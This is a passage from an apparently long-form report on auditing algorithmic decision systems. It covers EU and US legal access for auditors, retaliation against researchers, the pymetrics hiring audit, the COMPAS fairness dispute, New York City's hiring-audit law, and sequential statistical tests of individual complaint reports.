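Hiring, welfare and policing systems fall under a different EU law, the AI Act, which classes many of them as "high-risk". The national authorities that enforce it can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can also demand its source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks haven't been enough. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation, and can ask for a technical test if the documentation isn't enough to answer their question. The Commission's AI Office can itself evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and appoint independent experts to help.

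The Act gives individuals two rights. Anyone with reason to think an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the authority. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can also ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. A rejected job applicant could therefore learn why an employer's software marked her down, but not whether it marked women down more often than men.

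The Act contains nothing like Article 40, so a researcher can't apply for a hiring company's data. This is because the Act grew out of product safety law, under which manufacturers check their own products and public inspectors check the manufacturers. For most high-risk uses, the developer assesses whether the system complies. Outsiders can consult a public register of high-risk systems, but only authorities can see the entries for policing and migration. Outsiders can also submit their findings as a complaint, which the authority must take into account but need not investigate.

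Auditors may do best to persuade an equality body to request the access they can't request themselves. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did something similar in its analysis of the childcare benefits algorithm. This works only if the equality body has the staff and interest to take on the case. The auditors also have to let someone else choose the test.

Most of the relevant duties haven't taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies now have until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

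### Asking for one's own data

Affected people can sometimes get records that a professional auditor can't. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. They don't need a university post, a research plan or a regulator's approval. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can't charge for the first copy. Britain kept the same right when it left the EU.

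The audit *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* shows how individual requests can add up to evidence of a pattern. Its researchers worked with drivers and union organisers to combine the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering 1.5 million trips. With records from so many drivers over several years, they could compare pay before and after Uber introduced a new pricing system. They found that pay had fallen while Uber's share of fares had risen.

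The main limitation is that each person can obtain only their own data. An auditor who wants to compare women with men must recruit both, and auditors of a hiring system would need to find enough people who had applied for similar jobs. Finding enough drivers is much easier, because they often belong to the same union and each has thousands of trips. The company may also send the records late, with columns missing, or in a format that takes weeks to clean.

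The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened this right in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the company that ran the check must explain clearly how it had used her data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. If a company objects on grounds of trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

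This right may extend to some social media feeds. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, didn't rule out that showing someone particular content could count as such a decision, notably when the consequences for that person are serious. A teenager whose feed filled up with dieting videos might have a case, though disliking the recommendations wouldn't be enough.

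Audits like the Uber one could become harder. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies complain that employees and litigants use these requests to burden them or to gather evidence, which is sometimes true. But the Uber drivers were also gathering evidence, and a company could argue that a vague ban on "abuse" covers requests like theirs.

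### Testing without permission in the United States

American auditors have no general right to a company's data, and the law can stop them from collecting their own. A résumé audit usually requires invented applicants, and most job sites forbid false accounts in their terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. Prosecutors sometimes treated a breach of a website's terms as a violation of the Act, and under that reading an auditor who invented an applicant could go to prison.

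Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper proposed algorithm audits as a research programme, challenged the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with other researchers and a media company. Two of the researchers planned to create fictitious accounts on hiring sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled that breaking a public website's terms of service isn't by itself a crime under the Act. It therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such tests. Other courts didn't have to follow its reading of the Act.

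The Supreme Court took a similar view the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the law concerns whether someone may enter a part of a computer system, not why they do so. This makes it hard to prosecute an auditor for using an ordinary account in a forbidden way. However, the Court didn't decide whether a written rule is enough to close off part of a system, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

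In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms. It said, for example, that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental sites wouldn't justify charges. Discrimination auditors do much of their work this way. The same policy protects good-faith security research, but it defines that as looking for security flaws, so auditors testing for racial bias have to rely on the protection for breaking a website's terms. The department can change the policy without asking Congress.

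A company can still sue for breach of contract. The data firm hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles, and an appeals court found in 2022 that this probably didn't break the computer-fraud law. But later that year a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A company can also easily close an auditor's account, which may end the audit.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or by a company, not to punish people who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two such promises to testers, and hundreds of researchers signed an accompanying open letter. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits if they followed rules on disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts, which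 is a risk because a tester who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions looks much like a user who intends to build a bomb.

Companies reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent organisations could screen testers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal when they close an account. Independent screening seems better. If the company decides who is acting in good faith, it can reject people whose findings embarrass it, and an appeal may come too late for the audit. But screening would favour people with institutional connections, which affected people who notice a problem at home usually lack.

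The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have given approved researchers access to platform data and protected some independent research from lawsuits, but Congress passed neither the 2021 version nor the 2023 version. Researchers also asked for an exemption from US copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks, so that they could test generative AI for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, partly because it thought the researchers' real obstacles were account bans and terms of service. Auditors therefore have to rely on the narrow reading of the computer-fraud law, the Justice Department's policy and the promises of individual companies, many of which cover only security research.

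### Retaliation against auditors

In the best-known case of a company shutting out auditors, researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded which political advertisements Facebook showed them and why. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop. In August 2021 it closed the researchers' accounts, which also ended their access to its advertising archive and to CrowdTangle.

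Facebook said that the extension collected data about people who hadn't agreed to it, and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. Facebook had reason to be careful, because the settlement had cost it $5 billion after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained millions of users' data through an academic's app. But the researchers replied that the other people in their data were advertisers, whose names were already public. Facebook soon acknowledged that the settlement hadn't required it to close the accounts. Two days after the closure, an FTC official wrote to the company that the settlement didn't prevent it from making an exception for good-faith research. The researchers lost access to Facebook's own tools, but volunteers could go on using the extension, which gave the researchers data that Facebook didn't control.

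AlgorithmWatch, a small organisation in Berlin, gave up sooner. Its volunteers had used a similar extension to show which posts Instagram favoured. In 2021 it ended the project after Facebook objected that it broke the terms of service and privacy law. Facebook denied threatening to sue, but AlgorithmWatch didn't think it could afford to risk a lawsuit.

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in California over reports that the platform was failing to deal with hateful posts. X claimed that the campaign group had scraped its site, improperly used another organisation's login to a data service, and selected misleading data to frighten off advertisers. It wanted tens of millions of dollars for lost revenue. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case under a state law against suits that punish speech, and found that X's main purpose was to punish CCDH for its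 criticism. X appealed. Even a group that wins has to spend time and money on its defence, and few small auditors could have paid for one.

Governments can retaliate too. On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the EU fined X, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans. They were Imran Ahmed, CCDH's British chief executive; Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites for advertisers; two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner responsible for the DSA. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organised efforts to make American platforms suppress views they opposed.

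The five do try to change what platforms allow. CCDH has called on advertisers to leave sites that carry hateful content, and American users whose posts a platform removes may well see that as an attack on their speech. But CCDH also runs audits, such as tests of chatbots and video feeds using accounts that pose as 13-year-olds. External auditors who find a harm usually want somebody to act on it, so a rule that treats pressure on a platform as censorship can apply to almost any audit that makes a recommendation.

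Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, so the government's decision put him at risk of deportation. He sued, and within two days a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or removing him. The other four lived in Europe, so they did not risk losing a home in the United States. For researchers like them, the immediate effect is that they cannot attend a conference, meet a company's engineers or give evidence to Congress in person.

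## Why can a system pass one audit and fail another?

Hiring software sold by pymetrics passed two checks before it failed a third. In a 2021 study that the company funded, academics inspected seven of its models and agreed that pymetrics had constrained the models during training to avoid racial gaps. In 2023, the company's researchers compared how often the software recommended applicants from different groups and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) then analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. It found that the software put Black applicants at a legally significant disadvantage in 10.6% of the positions that could be tested.

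All three findings can be true. The funded study looked at how the company built a few models, the company's analysis looked at all its recommendations together, and the third study looked at what happened to real applicants for each job.

### What the third study measured

People who apply to an employer that uses pymetrics play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thinking. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58.2% of applicants. Employers rarely consider the rest, since a position attracts about 2,400 applications.

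Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, so the software passed, as the company had found.

Only 772 positions had enough data for a separate test of how Black applicants fared. Of these, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. Because so many tests will produce some false positives, the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions (10.6%), about four of which might be false positives. Nearly a third of Black applicants had applied to at least one of the 82. The same test flagged 5.3% of positions for Asian applicants.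 If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

The result also depended on which groups the audit compared. Only 1.8% of positions had adverse impact against women, so an audit by sex alone would have found little. But half of the Black women in the data had applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women.

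About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it, and if an employer refuses, its positions can't be tested for adverse impact by race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that complete data would reveal more adverse impact, because they had to leave out applicants with no recorded race and positions with too few applicants whose race was recorded. The number of people affected would very likely rise, but the share of positions with adverse impact could rise or fall, since nobody knows whether the untested positions are better or worse than the tested ones.

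Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. During the investigation, the employer may defend the test as necessary for the job. The researchers couldn't tell whether the games predicted good work, whether a fairer model would have worked as well, or whom the employers hired.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose that two groups apply for two jobs. Job A treats them identically and job B does not.

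| | Selected, first group | Selected, second group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| Both jobs pooled | 360 of 600 | 336 of 600 | 0.93 | 1.4 |

If the second group had got through at the first group's rate in job B, 24 more of its members would have got through. The pooled figures still include this shortfall, but job A has five times as many applicants, so the pooled gap is small enough to pass the four-fifths rule and could easily be due to chance.

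Pooling can also cancel out biases that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Averaged across both kinds of job, the tool looks fair, even though it disadvantages Black applicants who want to work in finance.

Pooling results across jobs can also show a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of group. If 80 of the first group's 100 applicants choose the easier job and 80 of the second group's 100 choose the harder one, the pooled acceptance rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio between them is 0.47, even though both groups were accepted at the same rate within each job.

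US guidelines assess employers job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that audits of a vendor should do the same. They are right that auditors shouldn't rely on the pooled ratio alone, but pooling can help show whether a gap is due to chance. If an employer selects 12 of 20 people from one group and 8 of 20 from another for one position, the gap could well be chance. If fifty positions all show that gap, it almost certainly isn't, but auditors will only notice this if they combine the results. They should report both the pooled and job-by-job ratios, and treat a clean pooled result as weak evidence about any particular job.

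### Rejected by every employer

A vendor that serves 156 employers can also reject the same person repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where an applicant is not recommended for any position she applied to. They had predicted that this would become more common under algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations make decisions with the same or similar algorithms.

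Most people in the data applied to only one position, but more than half a million applied to several. Among those who applied to four, the software rejected 10% for all four. If rejections were independent and each position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 4% got no recommendation, compared with one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. When the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate instead of the average, they also found that far more people were rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce.

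Employers may repeatedly reject the same applicant because they share models or data. Different employers shared 42 of the models, and an applicant turned down by a shared model at one company will get the same score at the next company that uses it. However, few people applied to two companies that shared a model. More often, the models were different but used the same game results, which pymetrics stores and reuses for 330 days, so a poor result can also count against an applicant in later applications.

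Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what independent decisions would produce. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may be a feature of centralised screening.

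This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Someone poorly suited to every job she applies for will be rejected repeatedly even by employers who decide independently. The researchers acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality, so they can show that rejections are concentrated among the same people, but not how many of those people were wrongly rejected.

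They also tested whether applying more widely would help. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its models, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models. People apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, however, so the researchers also limited each person to jobs linked to their own by shared applicants. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

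### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without work?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether systemic rejection is a harm in itself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the usual objection rests on a mistake. Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. If they share a ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and the third candidate gets no job. If they use different rankings, one candidate still gets no job. Sharing an algorithm affects who is left out, but how many people are left out depends on the number of jobs.

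If firms use different algorithms, an applicant who misses one firm's cut-off might clear another's. Hedden and Raghavan argue that any example in which this gets more people hired in total also assumes more jobs. They also doubt that having a person look at your application is worth much if you still don't get the job. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, disagrees. She argues that people whom every screening algorithm excludes could reasonably object if a cheap alternative, such as some random selection, would let more of them be considered.

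A more worrying possibility is that one biased algorithm will shut out a whole racial group. Hedden and Raghavan think this depends on which algorithms are available. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded, and using different ones might prevent this. If none is that extreme, a shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but several different ones still could, because a person can come second on every list and get nothing. They add that bias is easier to find and correct when there is only one algorithm to examine. In the pymetrics study, for example, a single set of records let outsiders check 156 employers.

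Their argument about the number of jobs is convincing, so the 4% figure shouldn't be read as an increase in unemployment. It is less reassuring for a person whom the games have misjudged. Ten employers judging her separately would make different mistakes, so she would probably get past some of them, but she may get past none if all ten rely on the same game results. Hedden and Raghavan accept a related objection, that several independent algorithms can together choose better candidates than one algorithm of the same quality, because their errors differ. Employers could get this benefit by combining many algorithms into one, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure that this is practical.

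None of this affects the finding of adverse impact. A position for which the system recommends Black applicants at 60% of the white rate would fail the four-fifths rule even if its employer were the vendor's only customer.

### How COMPAS could be both fair and unfair

The pymetrics studies differed in which records they compared. In the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, the two sides examined the same kind of prediction but used different measures of fairness.

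*Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), compared the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The scores were wrong about Black and white defendants roughly equally often, but in different ways. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled likely future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants had more often been labelled low risk. Adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and sex didn't remove the difference.

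Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis and defended the test's accuracy. It argued that COMPAS treated the races alike because its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in every group. If 60% of Black defendants with a high score reoffend, so should 60% of white defendants with that score.

Both sides could be right about their own measure. The conflict comes from the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends. For example, a score could be equally well calibrated for two groups of 100 people even though 50 people reoffend in the first group and 40 in the second.

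| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Flagged as high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 50, of whom 30 reoffend |
| Not flagged | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 50, of whom 10 reoffend |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged people who reoffend | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50, or 60% | 20 of 60, or 33% |
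| False negative rate | 5 of 50, or 10% | 10 of 40, or 25% |

A judge can interpret a flag the same way for either group. But among people who will never reoffend, those in group 1 are almost twice as likely to be flagged as those in group 2.

No adjustment to the score can remove the conflict altogether. Let b be a group's base rate, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m the false negative rate. The score correctly flags a share b(1 − m) of the group. Since these people make up a share v of everyone flagged, the people wrongly flagged must amount to b(1 − m)(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − b, gives the false positive rate:

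false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

For group 1 this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.60, and for group 2 it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.33, as in the table. If v and m are the same in both groups but b is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Real scores wrongly flag many people. In Broward County, only 61% of the people COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend were arrested again.

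A court could insist on equal error rates and give up calibration. If group 1 had group 2's error rates, about 69% of the people flagged in group 1 would reoffend, compared with 60% in group 2. Judges would then have to know a defendant's group to interpret the flag.

The choice between the two measures depends on what happens to the people flagged, such as being jailed or being offered drug treatment. An auditor who reports only one makes that choice for the reader, so an audit should report both, along with the base rates.

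Base rates need checking too, because courts and auditors usually measure reoffending by arrests. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in each group really commit another crime, but the police also arrest ten innocent people from group 1. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 40%, and a score that flags more people in group 1 will look perfectly calibrated. Neither ProPublica's measure nor Northpointe's can detect this error, because both use arrests to determine who reoffended.

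### When a system accurately predicts the wrong thing

Researchers measured the same kind of problem in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, although the programme was meant for people who needed the most help (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*). Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Researchers reported in *Science* in 2019 that correcting this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

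An auditor who compared the predictions with patients' later bills could have passed this system, because its developer had designed it to predict costs and it did so competently. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of how ill the patients were, which required health records as well as the system's outputs.

The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same disparity. It then worked with the researchers on a version of the algorithm that predicted health as well as cost, which greatly reduced the disparity.

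Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit which starts after an institution has chosen a system's objective may give an unequal policy the authority of a technical certificate. They want every audit of an important system to state who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why the quantity it predicts is a fair substitute for the real goal. They believe nobody could then have dismissed the difference between cost and need as a minor technical choice. That seems optimistic, because a developer could have sincerely written that sick people cost more, and most readers would have agreed. But outsiders would still have known which assumption to test.

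Hiring software often uses similarity to the existing workforce as a substitute for job performance. A pymetrics model learns to find applicants who resemble current employees in the role, and the employer influences it mainly by choosing those employees. An audit may confirm that the model finds similar applicants without showing that they would be good at the job, or that others would be worse.

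### New York City's compulsory audits

When a law requires an audit, officials must make these choices in advance. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer does not have to reach any particular ratio, but it must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates in New York that it uses such a tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

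The law requires auditors to test for only one kind of harm. They don't have to examine bias by disability or age, check whether the tool predicts good work, or compare error rates. The law may also allow the pooling that hid the disparities at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers before calculating the ratios. If this is allowed, an employer with badly skewed selection rates for a job could publish a reassuring figure drawn mostly from other companies' applicants.

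For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Other researchers who tried to collect every published audit had found 116 by early November 2024.

Employers with missing audits may still be complying with New York City's hiring law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city takes this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person. An employer that says its recruiters only glance at the score can decide that it is exempt. Jacob Metcalf, who worked on the student study, told a reporter that this gives employers "almost unlimited discretion", according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Outsiders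 can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Employers with poor figures have the strongest reason to conclude that they are exempt, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement ineffective. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. According to DLA Piper, the department also had not followed its own review procedure or consulted the city's technology office. The department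 accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including that it handle complaints better and ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

Enforcement may now become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research division for data-heavy investigations. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, and the law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. But these changes concern the department's work in general and don't close the exemption or stop employers from pooling. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which may at least produce better evidence.

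The federal standard behind the ratios has become less secure. The four-fifths rule comes from disparate-impact law, under which an employment test can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against such liability. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows calls the order an attack on a foundational civil rights protection. Burrows, who formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces this law, argues that it remains one of the few ways to hold employers responsible for automated hiring. If federal agencies stop pursuing such gaps, an applicant will have more trouble getting anyone to act on an impact ratio of 0.60, even though it still describes the same gap.

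### Independence and access

Employers hire the auditors that are considered independent under Local Law 144. Auditors usually have to give up independence to get access, but the three pymetrics studies suggest that the terms of access matter at least as much as the auditor's job title.

Payment is the most visible of these terms. Pymetrics funded the 2021 study, which doesn't make the finding false but gives readers a reason to ask what the researchers left out. They left out a good deal because they were checking whether pymetrics built its models the way it described. A model that treats groups equally on the data used to build it can still treat them unequally when different people apply. The researchers also examined only seven of the more than 500 models the company used.

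An honest, well-qualified auditor can therefore reach a favourable result by answering the question the client asked. Readers can allow for the fact that the client paid for the audit, but the client's control over its scope is harder to correct for. An audited organisation can also choose what auditors see, such as by giving them its best models or cleanest records, and auditors may need access to a model's internals to detect dishonest answers.

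Bommasani and colleagues had an unusually good agreement with pymetrics. They could study how the company's models performed across employers and compare groups in whatever ways they found useful. The company had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could demand the removal only of confidential information. It couldn't veto or edit the findings, but if they were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper record its efforts.

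The agreement still left pymetrics with some power. The researchers needed its written consent to use the data for anything else, and either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers would then have kept their right to publish but would have had to stop using the data. They also couldn't share the records and had to delete them within a day of the agreement's end. Readers therefore have to trust the researchers' account of data that only they and the company have seen, because other researchers can't repeat the analysis without making their own deal.

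Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a more cooperative arrangement. Outside assessors would examine both a system and how an organisation built it, and would interview everyone from managers to the people affected. They would work throughout development, when problems are cheaper to fix. The researchers tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. The arrangement's main weakness is that it may be voluntary, so an organisation that expects a bad report could decline.

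pymetrics did let researchers in, and they published findings that its competitors won't want to see about themselves. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own paper will discourage other vendors from sharing data, or even from recording applicants' race. They recommend that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for the largest platforms. Without such a duty, the next vendor can learn from this case that the safest data to share is none.

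## Can individual complaints reveal a systematic harm early?

Employers had already turned the applicants away by the time researchers found adverse impact in the pymetrics data. Most audits that compare real outcomes come this late. Auditors wait until an organisation has made thousands of decisions, then obtain the records and publish, while the system stays in use. The Markup's analysis of American mortgage approvals, for example, was published in 2021 and used applications from 2019. Tests with matched inputs can start sooner, but auditors have to guess which groups to compare.

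People harmed by a system may notice a problem within days, but each sees only one case. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting people's reports about a single system in a database and testing, as each report arrives, whether any group is reporting unusually often. A complaint then counts as evidence about the system even if it changes nothing for the person who made it.

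Medicine already has databases like this. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) takes reports of suspected side effects from patients, health workers and manufacturers. People who monitor these databases usually compare how often a symptom is reported with its historical rate. Dai and colleagues instead compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who could have reported.

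### From reports to harm

The person running the database has to know what share of everyone who deals with the system belongs to each group. Call this share μ⁰, and call the group's share of the reports μ. The administrator chooses a factor β, greater than 1, and tests two hypotheses for every group:

H₀: μ ≤ βμ⁰  H₁: μ > βμ⁰

Rejecting H₀ shows that the group sends in more than β times its expected share of reports. That may be because it suffers more harm, or because its members complain more readily. To separate the two, start from Bayes' rule, which gives:

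μ / μ⁰ = Pr(report | group) / Pr(report)

A reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harmed person. Write ρ for that number in the whole population and ρ_G for the same number in the group. Then:

μ / μ⁰ = (ρ_G / ρ) × relative risk

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group reports at most b times as readily as average, ρ_G / ρ can't exceed b. So whenever μ / μ⁰ is at least β:

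relative risk ≥ β / b

If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants but sends 17.5% of reports, then β = 1.75. If no group sends over 25% more reports per harmed person than average, then b = 1.25 and the group's relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are harmed and 400 of them send a report, the average is 0.4 reports per harmed person, and no group sends more than 0.5. The group has 1,000 members and sends 70 of the reports, so at least 140 of its members were harmed. That is 14% of the group, compared with 10% of all applicants.

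The administrator doesn't need to know how many people the system harmed or how many of them didn't complain. But b is an assumption that the reports can't confirm. If the group complains twice as readily as average, the same figures show only that its relative risk is at least 0.875, so its members may be at lower risk than average.

With stronger assumptions, reports can also indicate how common the harm is within a group. Suppose 4% of all applicants report, and in one group, unharmed members report at the same rate while harmed members report at 8%. If 6% of the group reports, half of its members were harmed.

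### Checking after every report

The 17.5% in the example is a long-run share. Seven of the first 40 reports would also be 17.5%, but that could easily happen by chance. An ordinary z-test can't show whether it did, because the test is designed to be run once, on a fixed amount of data. If an administrator runs it after every report, each run adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance of one grows.

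A sequential test allows for repeated looks. Dai and colleagues tried several and favour one that works like a bet. The administrator starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if its share were exactly βμ⁰. Each report multiplies the money by:

1 + λ(x − βμ⁰)

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't. The size of the bet, λ, is between 0 and 1, and the algorithm adjusts it based on earlier reports. In the example, βμ⁰ is 0.175, so with λ at 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.41 and any other report multiplies it by 0.91. If the group sends 17.5% of the reports, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

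A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, however long they play. An administrator who raises the alarm at $10 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often they check.

When testing many groups, the administrator applies the Bonferroni correction. For 115 groups and the same 10% overall risk, the money for a group has to reach $1,150. Testing ten times as many groups would raise the target to $11,500, but because winnings multiply, reaching it takes only about a third more evidence. The administrator can also start with a low β and, after an alarm, rerun the test with higher values to learn how over-represented the group is.

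Small groups are still at a disadvantage. If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test will usually flag the larger one first.

### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai and colleagues first ran their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in order of arrival and used 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm only until 5 April, after 80 reports.

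Doctors had already described individual cases in early 2021, but the studies that confirmed young men as the group most at risk came later. The researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, and in about 80 of those orders the betting test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports, so the result didn't depend much on the order.

The trial was easier than real monitoring in one important respect, because the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that an administrator could have learned from the early case studies to watch for myocarditis. Someone watching 1,000 possible side effects without that hint would need a much larger correction. By the betting test's formula, each alarm would require a little over twice as much evidence. With a signal as strong as this one, the alarm would still come quickly.

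The researchers also had to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people. Official figures gave vaccinations by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers multiplied the two shares.

### Refused mortgages

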